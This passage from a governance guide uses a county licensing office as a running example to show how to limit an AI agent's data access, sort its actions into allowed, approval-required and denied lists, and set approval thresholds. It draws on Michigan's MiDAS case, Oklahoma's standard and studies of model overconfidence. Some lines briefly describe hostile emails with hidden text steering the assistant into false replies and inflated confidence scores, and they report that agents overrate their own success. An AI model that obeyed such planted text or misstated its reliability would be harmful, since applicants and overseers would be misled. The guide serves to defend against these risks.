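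In the county, a small program could extract the licence number from each email and choose a request type from a fixed list, so the assistant would never see the email itself. Adding a field for "other comments" would expose the assistant to the attack again. An email that disputes a late fee and mentions a new address wouldn't fit the fields, so it would go to a clerk. The method works best on simple questions, which a script could probably answer without the assistant.

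An assistant that meets the rule can still make mistakes or have more access than it needs, and Meta warns that a person may approve a harmful action without reviewing it. AEPD regards the rule as a minimum for security, and data protection law requires more.

### Purpose limits and protected data

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that collected personal data for one purpose must tell people before using it for another. AEPD's guide explains that law without adding to it, and stresses that using an agent is not a purpose in itself. It suggests starting the legal analysis by imagining that an office assistant or an outside firm did the same work with the same data, a test that is also useful outside Europe.

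Purpose limits are harder to maintain with agents because a broad goal can make any data they can reach seem relevant. The county collected payment histories to manage fees. If the assistant began using late payments to decide which applications were suspicious, that would be a new use, even though it had permission to read those fields. Oklahoma bars agents from starting new uses of sensitive or federally protected data on their own. According to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* (2026), Türkiye's data protection authority lists purpose limitation among the main risks in its March 2026 guidance.

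Oklahoma's standard requires agents to comply with existing law on federal tax information, health information, criminal justice information and education records. A person must approve before an agent accesses or sends such data beyond an approved use, and none of it may go into a public or unapproved AI system.

A licensing file can easily contain a tax clearance, a medical certificate or a background check. For a first pilot, it is simplest to give the assistant no access to these documents. Otherwise the office must show that the assistant, its supplier and its logs all meet the rules for every class of data. Applicants may also attach such documents without being asked, so a clerk rather than the assistant should open attachments. This will slow replies to some emails the county hoped to answer faster, such as the one with last year's form attached. The office could later relax the limit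 for a standard renewal form that software can recognise.

### Which AI material is a public record

Privacy rules encourage an office to delete data, but records law may require it to keep some. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, from August 2026, explains how federal agencies should tell which material to keep. Whether material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it, or saving it in an agency system for official business. Using an AI platform doesn't create a record by itself.

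| Material | Likely a federal record | Likely not a federal record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system, and circulated or used officially | Early research questions that the employee never uses or shares |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Results the agency never acts on |
| Audit trails | Captured by the agency for an investigation | Kept only to jog an employee's memory |

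Agencies may destroy federal records only under an approved schedule. If a record is needed for less than 180 days and has no financial or legal obligation attached, the agency can destroy it when it is no longer needed. It can destroy a record used to create a later one once the later record exists. An email written with AI follows the schedule for emails.

The county must follow its own state's records law, but the federal test is a sensible model. Under that test, a reply sent to an applicant would count as a record. A draft that a clerk approves would probably be an intermediate record, which the office could delete once the final reply exists. The federal guidance covers people who use AI to research, summarise, draft, revise or transcribe, but not agents that change records or route cases. By its reasoning, a log that the office relies on to show what the assistant did would also be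 a record. The Australian Government's advice on agents is broader, and recommends capturing prompts, inputs and outputs throughout the workflow wherever record-keeping requires them.

None of this requires the assistant to have a memory. The county can keep the reply in the case file and the log in a separate system, then clear everything the assistant holds. Fischer (2026) states in *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* that the federal guidance covers only records law, so an agency that follows it still has to check privacy and security separately.

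### Whether the data is ready

Limits on access don't help if the data is wrong. Under the Australian Government's addendum on agents, agencies "must not progress beyond early design or experimental stages" until they have confirmed the quality, governance and security of their data and assessed it as fit for the agent's level of autonomy. The office should do this check before the county's pilot because the system would answer real applicants, even though an agency could argue that a pilot is still experimental.

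The same data can be good enough for drafts that a clerk reviews but too poor for automatic replies. A clerk who knows the renewal calendar may spot an out-of-date expiry date in a draft, whereas an automatic reply would repeat it. Wrong email addresses matter most here, because the county uses them both to choose the record and to deliver the answer. Before launch, a clerk can compare a sample of records with recent renewal forms and correct any errors.

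### The county's data lines

The county enters the following in its boundary document.

- **Read:** The assistant may read the email thread as plain text, the published renewal rules, and three fields from the one record that software has matched to the sender: expiry date, missing documents and current fee. It may not open attachments or read home addresses, payment histories, or tax, health or criminal-justice documents.
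- **Change:** It may write only drafts, routing entries and refund proposals. It may not alter a licence record.
- **Remember and log:** It carries nothing from one case to another. The log records each tool, time, outcome and type of value, and the county keeps replies and logs for as long as its records schedule requires.
- **Send:** Once the assistant has opened a record, its reply may go only to the email address on that record, after a clerk has approved it. The model supplier is the only other outside recipient of applicants' data, under a contract that bars it from training on the data and sets a date for deletion.
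- **Before launch:** A clerk checks a sample of records for wrong email addresses, expiry dates and fees, and the office's data owner signs the result.

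## Sorting each action into allowed, approval-required or denied

The data lines set what the county's assistant can see and where it can send information. The office still has to assign each operation on its map to the allowed, approval-required or denied list. Instinct is a poor guide because some of the most routine operations, such as answering an email, cannot be undone. Asking the same five questions in the same order makes the choice more consistent.

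1. **Does the law let a machine do this at all?** If not, the action goes on the denied list. If the law requires a person to decide, it is at least approval-required.
2. **Does it affect someone's rights, money or access to a service?** If so, a person must approve it. If the action is itself the decision, such as refusing a licence, the office denies it to the agent and an official takes it.
3. **Can staff undo it?** If they have no tested way to do so within a set time, a person must approve it.
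4. **Does it leave the agency?** If so, a person must approve it.
5. **Would anyone notice a mistake?** If not, a person must approve it, or the office must add a check that would catch the mistake.

An action belongs on the allowed list only if it passes all five tests. The office should sort each action together with whatever the connected system does next.

The legal question comes first because safeguards can't change who must legally make a decision. An office can write an undo procedure, keep a message inside the building or check a sample of cases each week, and each of these may improve the answer to a later question. An office that leaves the legal question until last may build all its safeguards around an action it was never entitled to automate.

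### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS at Michigan's unemployment agency could accuse someone of fraud, reach a finding and begin to collect money without anyone at the agency taking part. About two years after launch, the federal government told the agency that the software could not lawfully make fraud findings. MiDAS followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, and was not an AI agent. The harm therefore came from what the agency let the software do alone, not from an unpredictable model.

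The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the sequence in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020). When an employer's wage reports didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they used the online system and 14 if they used the mail. MiDAS treated failure to answer as intentional fraud. It treated certain multiple-choice answers the same way, even when claimants indicated that they hadn't meant to give false information, and it had no way to assess intent. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded repayment with a penalty and interest, then moved to intercept tax refunds. The agency could then garnish wages. One plaintiff who hadn't answered a questionnaire in her online account received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

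Many of the mismatches arose because the agency averaged wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. The average is $500 a week, so the claimant seems to have hidden $500 in each of those eight weeks. State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency's ongoing review of cases with some staff involvement had so far overturned 6,872 of 14,454 findings, and that 72% of the reversals involved averaged quarterly wages.

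*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) gives the final figures. The agency reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed the fraud finding in 85% of the 40,195 cases the computer had resolved, and in 44% of the 22,589 cases the computer had started and passed to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

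The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, though the agency may have referred different kinds of cases to them. The 44% figure is more useful to an office that plans to rely on approval. Staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees as the software, so a person could take part in a case without exercising much judgment.

A consulting firm had advised the agency to have MiDAS propose decisions for an examiner to review, which would have made a fraud finding an approval-required action. The agency's policy director testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees, according to the 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. In September 2015, a month after the agency switched off automatic findings, a US Department of Labor official wrote that "the determination may not be made by an automated system". The agency's director replied that her staff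 had searched the regulations and found no such limit. In November the department formally found that the practice had broken federal regulations, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

In 2022, Michigan announced the settlement of a class action by people who said the state had wrongly seized their pay and tax refunds (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*). In a separate federal case, an appeals court gave two supervisors immunity in 2023. According to the judgment (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*), the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost anything, but the judges did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

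A fraud finding fails all five questions. Federal rules barred a machine from making it, it took people's money, repayment came years later, and the notice went to someone outside the agency. Mistakes also stayed hidden because some notices went to old addresses or to online accounts people no longer checked. Several plaintiffs said they learned of the finding only when the government took a tax refund or sent a statement of debt.

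### What the law restricts now

Current rules on automated decisions differ most in whether they still apply when a human approver is really involved in the decision.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers | Does a human final decision take the case outside it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Most federal departments | Systems, including rule-based ones, that make or support an administrative decision | No |
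| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Organisations that handle personal data under EU law | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22C | Organisations that handle personal data under UK law | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful |
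| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | AI output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | No |

Canada's rule covers more ordinary office work than the others. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the Directive applies even when an officer makes the decision and the system only provides a summary or recommendation. It also applies to a pilot whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. It does not cover forwarding emails by defined keywords or clerical checks, such as confirming that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, but it does cover sorting applications by criteria that the machine has worked out for itself. So a federal office that let a model choose where to route renewal applications could come under the Directive, while one that routed them by keyword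 might not.

A department then completes the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which puts the system at one of four impact levels. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. A project with 90 points scores 53%, which is Level III, or high impact. If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score, leaving 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. Human involvement rises with the level. Before an amendment in June 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allowed lower-level systems to make decisions without direct human involvement but required a person to make the final decision at higher levels. The levels also reflect how lasting the effects are, from brief and reversible at the lowest level to permanent at the highest.

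An office sorting an AI assistant's actions should treat "we don't know" as the unfavourable answer. If nobody can say whether routing a case restarts a deadline, the assistant shouldn't route cases on its own until someone finds out. This is the opposite of the rule for the Canadian form, where departments that don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score.

How European law treats a decision depends on whether a person really took part in it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London government innovation body and a law firm, cites EU regulators' guidance that human intervention must be meaningful, not a token. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and shortlists ten people. The manager glances at the list and invites all ten, so it's hard to say whether the manager or the tool made the decision.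 The Dutch data protection authority wants the human assessor to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Michigan staff who only followed the logic trees would probably not meet that requirement.

The UK loosened its rule in 2025, giving organisations more freedom to automate decisions and people a right to challenge the result. Its statute, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making*, still treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean* adds a practical test from recruitment, that the human must have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. A clerk who can only click "approve",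 or who sees the letter after it has been sent, doesn't meet this test.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, defines "high-impact" AI for US federal agencies. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on interests including civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to employment or critical government services. The memo lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including deciding requests for critical federal benefits, detecting fraud in government services and setting penalties. An official who thinks such a use isn't high-impact has to document why. High-impact uses require safeguards such as testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring and a route of appeal, though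 pilots that meet certain conditions are exempt.

The high-impact label depends on how much weight the output carries in the decision, so a human reviewer doesn't by itself remove it. If the county's assistant drafted a refusal with reasons and an officer signed it, the output would probably be a principal basis for the decision. It would hardly be one if the assistant reported an expiry date and the officer decided the renewal on other evidence. The memo also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so it wouldn't have covered MiDAS. Canada's Directive could have, since it includes rule-based systems. Offices should therefore apply the legal question to the action, whatever technology carries it out.

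None of the four rules in the table binds an American county. For each operation, county officials need to ask their lawyer whom the licensing law names to perform it, and whether that person may delegate it to someone else or to software. Canada requires federal departments to consult their lawyers at the concept stage, before they buy or build anything, and the county would do well to consult its lawyer equally early.

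### Oklahoma's levels, approvals and prohibitions

The State of Oklahoma standard is the most detailed binding example of how to answer the other questions. The state's chief information officer (CIO) classifies every agent by the highest level of autonomy it may exercise, and that level determines who must approve the agent.

| Level | What the agent does | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, observe | Searches, summarises or classifies, and changes nothing | Business owner |
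| 1, recommend | Drafts or proposes next steps for a person to act on | Business owner |
| 2, prepare | Sets up an action, such as an email or a record change, that runs after a person approves | Business and technical owners |
| 3, execute | Carries out approved actions within fixed rules, such as routing cases | Business, technical and executive owners, and the CIO |
| 4, orchestrate | Coordinates steps across several systems | The same four |
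| 5, delegate | Creates or directs other agents | The same four |

The business owner is accountable for the agent's purpose, the technical owner for its configuration and access, and the executive owner for the agency as a whole. The CIO judges the level by what the agent can do and what the agency has approved, not by a supplier's description alone.

An agent takes the level of its highest-level action, so allowing a single action can change the status of the whole agent. Under these rules, the county's assistant would be at level 3 because it routes cases on its own, even if a clerk had to approve every reply. Level 3 requires a written analysis of possible attacks, an entry in the state's register of agents, and continuous monitoring with real-time alerts. If a clerk confirmed each routing, the assistant could stay at level 2. For a small office, letting the agent do one minor task alone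 may create more work than it saves.

Whatever the level, Oklahoma requires human approval before an agent may:

- make a legally binding decision, or have a material influence on one
- affect whether someone qualifies for a benefit, service, licence or job, or is subject to enforcement or public safety measures
- commit the state's money or other resources
- approve a payment or another financial transaction
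- change an official record
- send a message outside the government in the state's name
- begin a procurement
- open, alter or shut down a user account
- put new code or settings into a live system
- read or pass on sensitive or federally protected data for a use that nobody has approved.

The list covers two of the five questions fairly well. It includes binding decisions, eligibility and money, which concern people's rights and access, and external communications, which leave the agency. The standard separately requires human approval wherever the law does, and another rule covers whether staff can undo an action. The list doesn't address whether anyone would notice a mistake, which Oklahoma handles mainly through monitoring and logs.

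Some of the actions in Oklahoma's separate set of prohibitions are approval-required in the terms used here, because an agent may do them once the right person agrees. Agents may not finalise legally significant decisions without human approval, change official records without authorisation, send external messages without the required approval, or create other agents without approval. Other actions are prohibited outright. An agent may not get around human review or access controls, reach systems outside its approved action space, pass itself off as a human user, monitor people beyond what the law allows, or put protected data into a public AI system. If an agency copied all of Oklahoma's prohibitions into its own denied list, a supervisor could still approve about half the entries.

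### The tested-rollback rule

Oklahoma also requires an agency to class every action an agent can take as reversible, conditionally reversible or irreversible. An action is irreversible if no documented procedure can fully reverse its effects within a set recovery period. The standard doesn't define "conditionally reversible". A sensible meaning is that staff can undo the action only under certain conditions, for instance if they catch a wrong fee status before the renewal deadline.

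An agent may not take an irreversible action unless the agency has a documented and tested way to roll it back or remedy it. Since an action that staff can roll back isn't irreversible, this exception mainly covers remedies, which limit the harm without restoring the earlier position. For example, nobody can unsend a letter that gives one applicant's address to another, but the office can have a rehearsed procedure to warn the first applicant, correct the record and report the breach.

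The agency must have a tested remedy when the agent acts alone. This requirement doesn't apply when a person must approve each action, so the agency may have no remedy if a clerk approves a mistake. It then relies heavily on the clerk to catch errors, and in Michigan a review overturned nearly half the findings that had gone to an investigator. The county should prepare a remedy for a wrongly sent reply in either case, since it needs one for its human staff anyway.

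Testing matters because a written undo procedure can miss a side effect. A clerk can move a wrongly routed case back to its old queue in seconds, but if the case system restarted the deadline when the case moved, the applicant has still lost time. The action isn't fully reversed until someone also restores the original date. A clerk can find this problem by routing a test case and moving it back.

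### Approving the envelope or approving each action

Oklahoma's standard leaves unclear whether a person must approve each change to official records and each external message, the two things an office assistant is most likely to do. Both are on the list of actions that need human approval. Yet the standard's examples of level 3 work include updating "approved records" and sending "approved communications" with limited human interaction. Under the standard, approval of the action authority envelope, the signed document that sets the agent's limits, also doesn't require a person to approve every action within it.

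On a strict reading, a person has to approve each record change and each message, so "approved communications" means messages that someone has already read and passed. The wording of the rollback rule supports this reading. It refers to cases where the standard's accountability requirements call for approval of "each individual action", and the list of ten is among those requirements. A level 3 agent could then still create tickets, route cases and schedule meetings alone, but for letters and official records it would work much like a level 2 agent. In an office like the county's, a clerk who spent two minutes on each reply would need two hours a day to approve 60 emails.

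On a broad reading, the official who signs the envelope has given the human approval for everything inside it. The passage on envelopes supports this reading, since it allows pre-approved actions without individual approval if they stay within the agreed rules and thresholds. One signature could then release all 2,400 replies in a pilot of the county's size. But the same list also covers payments and eligibility for licences, so the broad reading would seem to let one signature release those too. The prohibitions prevent the worst of this, because an agent may not "independently approve" licences or payments. For records and messages, they only rule out acting without authorisation or required approval, which a signed envelope might supply.

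The agency's duties for handling mistakes also depend on which reading it adopts. Sending an email can't be undone, so if the envelope is enough, the agency needs a tested remedy before the agent sends anything. It doesn't need one if a person approves each email.

The broad reading fits the level 3 examples better, but the strict one protects the public more. A possible compromise is to look at who chose the words. If an official has approved the exact text of a notice and the conditions for sending it, and software only fills in a date, a person has in effect approved the communication. But when a model composes each reply, nobody has approved the words until somebody reads them. An Oklahoma agency should get the CIO's answer in writing, since the CIO has to approve any level 3 agent anyway, and use the strict reading until it arrives. Other agencies can avoid the problem by stating, wherever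 a boundary document says "with approval", whether it means approval of the type of action or of each instance.

### Canada's exception and New South Wales's human-only work

The Government of Canada guide on agents, which is advisory for departments, sorts actions by their effects. If an agent's action would change the state of a system, by sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating a record, the design should include a review or confirmation step. An action is exempt only if its expected impact is "demonstrably low" and staff can trivially reverse it.

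Sending a reply fails the test because no one can reverse it, however harmless it seems. Changing an applicant's postal address is easy to reverse but may not be low-impact, since the renewal notice could go to the wrong house in the meantime. Moving a case from one internal queue to another can pass if the receiving officer can move it back and no deadline changes. Applied to Oklahoma's difficulty, the test would require a person to approve every message but allow some small record changes without approval.

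Because the guide says "demonstrably", the burden of proof is on the office that wants to skip the confirmation step. The county could meet it by having the assistant route 100 past emails in a test copy of the case system, then counting how many went to the wrong desk and timing how long each took to correct. The guide doesn't set a threshold, and the right one may change with volume, since one misrouted email is easy to move but several hundred on the same morning may not be.

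When an action cannot be fully undone, the guide recommends previews, human approval and ways to correct the result, such as withdrawing a message or notifying the people concerned. It also recommends a legal review to find uses where this irreversibility would make an agent inappropriate. Approval is therefore not always enough, and some irreversible actions belong on the denied list.

Digital NSW's advisory guideline explicitly includes denied actions under work that must remain "human-only". That phrase can cover more than a denied action. The office may forbid an agent to refuse a licence but still let it write the refusal for an officer to sign. If refusing licences is human-only work, the officer also weighs the evidence and writes the reasons. A finished draft gives an officer an answer before they have formed a view, a weakness that the European tests of meaningful involvement are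 meant to detect.

Digital NSW doesn't list which actions should be human-only, so each agency has to choose. The county uses the category for judgments about whether someone may keep or renew a licence. The assistant may tell the officer that a document is missing, because that is a fact in the record, but it may not assess whether the applicant's explanation is good enough.

### Why a denial outranks an approval

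Under deny by default, the software refuses any action the office has not yet sorted using the five questions. This matters because the county's case system may gain functions during the eight weeks. If a supplier's update adds a "merge duplicate records" button, the assistant can't use it until someone allows it. Oklahoma adds that an agent must stop and pass the case to a person if it meets an undefined condition or a conflict between its limits.

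When an action falls on more than one list, the strictest list has to apply, with denied first, then approval-required, then allowed. For example, if the assistant is allowed to route cases but not to close them, it can't route a case to a queue that closes every case it receives.

A supervisor who is entitled to cancel a licence still can't approve the assistant's request to do so if that action is on the denied list. The office decides what to deny in advance, with legal advice, after looking at the whole workflow, whereas an approver decides during the working day on a single request that may rest on a hostile email or a misunderstanding. If an approval could lift a denial, the denied list would merely be a second approval-required list, and an attacker would need to persuade only one busy person. The approver may also lack the power to take the action personally.

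The rule is less restrictive than it appears, because officers can still take actions that the assistant is denied. When a business writes to say that it has closed and wants its licence cancelled, the assistant passes the email to an officer, who cancels the licence under their own login. If such emails are common and the denial wastes time, the office can change the list through a review, but it shouldn't do so because of one urgent case.

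### The county's action table

The county sorts its operations assuming a lawyer has confirmed that licence and fee decisions belong to named officials and that software may help with correspondence. Before the pilot starts, the case-system administrator also has to switch off four automatic effects, so that reading an email doesn't mark it as handled, routing a case doesn't restart its deadline, sending a reply doesn't close the case, and proposing a refund doesn't mark the fee as unpaid. If the administrator can't switch off one of these effects, the office has to sort the action that triggers it again.

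| Action | List | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a renewal email as plain text | Allowed | It changes nothing for the applicant, and the email stays visible to clerks as unhandled. |
| Look up the expiry date, missing documents and current fee in the sender's matched record | Allowed | The access is read-only and covers one record, and a clerk sees the result before it leaves the office. |
| Draft a reply | Allowed | A clerk can correct or discard it, and nothing reaches the applicant. |
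| Route a case to an officer's queue | Allowed | It stays inside the office, and the officer who receives a wrong case will notice and can move it back. |
| Send a general answer from the published rules | Approval-required: renewal clerk | Nobody can recall it, and an applicant who relies on a wrong answer may not know it is wrong. |
| Send a reply that uses the applicant's record | Approval-required: renewal clerk | It discloses personal data outside the office and may affect whether the person renews on time. |
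| Submit a refund proposal | Approval-required: finance officer | It concerns the applicant's money, and the officer can check the payment history that the assistant can't see. |
| Approve or pay a refund, or waive a late fee | Denied | This is a decision about public money, which belongs to an official. |
| Change a field in a licence record, such as an address | Denied | A forged email could divert notices to a stranger, and the licence holder might not find out. |
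| Cancel, suspend, renew or refuse a licence | Denied | This decides someone's right to trade, and a wrong cancellation could shut a business before anyone corrected it. |
| Close a case | Denied | Staff would stop looking at it, so an applicant without a proper answer could go unnoticed. |
| Open an attachment or any record not matched to the sender | Denied | The assistant could read or disclose protected data that its purpose doesn't require. |

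## Setting the threshold at which a person must approve

The county's action table applies the same rule to every instance of an action. The assistant may route cases without approval, whether it handles one an hour or four hundred, and the finance officer sees every refund proposal, whether it is for $5 or $500. An approval threshold is the value, volume or condition at which the same action changes from allowed to approval-required.

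Money is the most familiar measure, because written delegations already let an officer spend up to a set sum. Under the five questions, a person would have to approve every payment, as the county requires. An office that makes an exception for small sums needs to know what else the exception would allow without approval.

### Kinds of threshold

| Threshold | Example: a person must approve | What gets past it |
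|---|---|---|
| Money per action | Any refund over $50 | Many small refunds, or a large one split into parts |
| Cumulative money or volume | Every refund once the day's total would pass $500 | A wrong payment early in the day |
| People affected | Any change that reaches more than one person | Serious harm to one person |
| Rate per hour | Every routing after the twentieth in an hour | A steady error at normal speed |
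| Departure from a template | Any notice whose wording differs from the approved text | The right wording sent to the wrong person |
| Missing or conflicting data | Any case where two records match the sender | Data that is complete, consistent and wrong |
| The model's stated confidence | Any case the model scores below 90% | A confident mistake |

A count of people should include everyone an action affects, not just the recipients of one message. For example, a single edit to the county's standard renewal letter could reach all 2,400 people who write in during the pilot.

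A rate threshold works best against loops and attacks. The county's 60 emails a day come to seven or eight an hour, so a limit of 20 an hour leaves room for a busy morning. But if the assistant sends every late-fee dispute to the wrong desk, it will still handle only seven or eight emails an hour, so the limit will never apply.

Software can check exactly whether a text departs from a template by comparing the two. IMDA describes how Tencent, the Chinese technology company, uses a similar check in its coding assistant. A developer can approve a type of command in advance, such as one that fetches documentation. If a later command starts the same way but also writes a file, the assistant can require fresh approval. The office equivalent is a notice in which only the name and date may change.

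### Why a limit per action needs a cap on the total

Suppose an office lets its agent pay refunds of up to $50 without approval. A fraudster could send 40 emails, each claiming $45, and take $1,800 with every payment under the limit. The office could also lose money through error. If the agent works from an out-of-date fee table, it may wrongly refund $45 to each of 60 people a day, or $13,500 in a working week. A clerk might make the same mistake but would probably become suspicious after the first dozen refunds, whereas an agent that handles each email separately, with no memory of the others, can't notice the pattern.

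A cumulative cap limits how much the office can lose in a day before anyone looks, however the agent or a fraudster divides the amount. If every refund needs approval once the day's total would pass $500, the agent can pay eleven refunds of $45 without approval, and a person sees the twelfth. The office can lose at most $500 before then. It should therefore set the cap at the most it could bear to lose in a day without review, and the limit per action at the largest single mistake it could tolerate.

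Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy firm described in IMDA's framework, sets both individual and combined limits for the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises limits on expense claims and daily allowances, and a ceiling on the combined bank transfer, set at base salary plus a margin. Small overpayments to every employee could stay within the individual limits but together exceed the ceiling.

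A cap works only if it covers the right period, agents and applicants. A $500 daily cap that resets at midnight lets the agent pay $500 just before midnight and $500 just after, so a rolling 24-hour cap is safer. Two agents with separate caps can lose twice as much as one. A single cap for the whole office lets a nuisance claimant use up the day's allowance and leave everyone else waiting for approval. A smaller cap per applicant would prevent this.

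The same reasoning applies to the agent's own running costs. The World Economic Forum suggests spending caps, per-task cost limits and rate limits, because an agent that keeps replanning and calling tools can run up a large bill even if each call costs very little.

### Whether the model's confidence can set the threshold

A confidence threshold is attractive because it seems to adapt to each case. The office has the model score its confidence in each draft and sends a clerk only the drafts that score below the threshold. For this to work, the scores need to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the drafts scored at 90% are right. They also need to discriminate, so that wrong drafts get lower scores than right ones.

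A model can be well calibrated without giving its wrong answers lower scores than its correct ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence. If 98% of the county's drafts were correct and the assistant scored every draft at 98%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate the 2% that were wrong from the rest.

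In practice most models are also overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their accuracy averaged 79%. The gap was widest on hard questions. When the models had to guess someone's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34% and they had a 10% chance of being right. On easy questions they were often underconfident. A fixed threshold would therefore tend to pass too many hard cases and send clerks too many easy ones.

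The reliability of stated confidence also varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored them by the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Guessing at random and reporting confidence to match would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst score, 0.367, came from a small Google model that was among the company's most recent at the time. An office that relies on confidence scores would have to test them again whenever its supplier switched models.

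The results are worse for agents that carry out long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model how likely each finished solution was to be correct. The average estimates were 73%, 77% and 61%, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. The estimates also barely separated successes from failures. Given one of each, the reviewing agents rated the success higher between 51% and 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped, but it still rated 45% of failed solutions at least 70% likely to be correct, down from 72%.

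A newer model was similarly overconfident but ranked its chances better. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical problems that it had at least an even chance of solving. For the 87 problems in the main analysis, its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only 10%. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had scored at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The scores were far too high to use as probabilities but fairly good for deciding which problems to try first.

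Renewal emails are much easier than open problems in geometry, so the county's assistant should be right far more often, but its confidence scores may not pick out its mistakes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent's confidence against the eventual outcome of its tasks in a simulated setting, and cut the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. The county would need the assistant to make that second distinction, because most of its emails contain much the same request.

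The model's stated confidence also doesn't protect against a hostile email. If hidden text can make the model write a false reply, it can probably also make the model report 99% confidence in that reply.

The office can therefore send an allowed action to a clerk when its confidence score is low, but it should never waive a required approval because the score is high. It can also use the scores to put the most doubtful drafts at the top of the queue. IMDA suggests including a confidence score in the approval request. Given figures like those Kaddour and colleagues found, an office should first test whether seeing the score helps clerks, since "95%" beside a wrong draft could discourage a clerk from checking it.

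### Who sets the approval points

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. An agent making that decision would have to judge its own reliability, which current models do badly. The county is the operator even if a supplier builds the assistant, so it should set its own approval points and treat the supplier's default settings as a proposal.

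The same guidance recommends that agents stop and pass a case to a person when they are uncertain. The two recommendations are compatible if the agent can add to the approvals the office requires but cannot waive any of them.

The six agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Kaddour and colleagues give a reason to doubt the first suggestion. When their three models predicted, before any work began, whether a task would succeed, all three agreed 87% of the time, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Predicting success differs from checking a proposed action, but an office still shouldn't treat agreement between models as independent confirmation.

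IMDA's voluntary framework suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a field like health care
- irreversible actions, such as sending messages, making payments or permanently deleting data
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

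The five questions already cover most of the first two. Unusual behaviour is a useful addition because it doesn't depend on the type of action, and a county could apply it to a case the assistant has routed three times. In a public office, user-set limits should let a clerk ask for more approvals than the boundary document requires, but not fewer. IMDA also recommends refusing the action by default when the approval system fails, for example because no supervisor can be reached.

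Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, sorted its internal IT requests into three tiers. According to IMDA, the company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

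The top tier also includes requests for system access, which Dayos classes as fully reversible. Staff can withdraw access, but the person will still know what they read before the audit. A public office would do better to leave access requests in the middle tier.

The World Economic Forum's playbook, which has no official force, puts more weight on the written record. Under it, an office sorts actions into much the same three lists and also keeps a register of "consequential events", those with a significant legal, financial, security or similar effect. Each entry gives the reason the event matters, whether staff can reverse it, the checkpoint, the approver and the person who takes over the case if something goes wrong.

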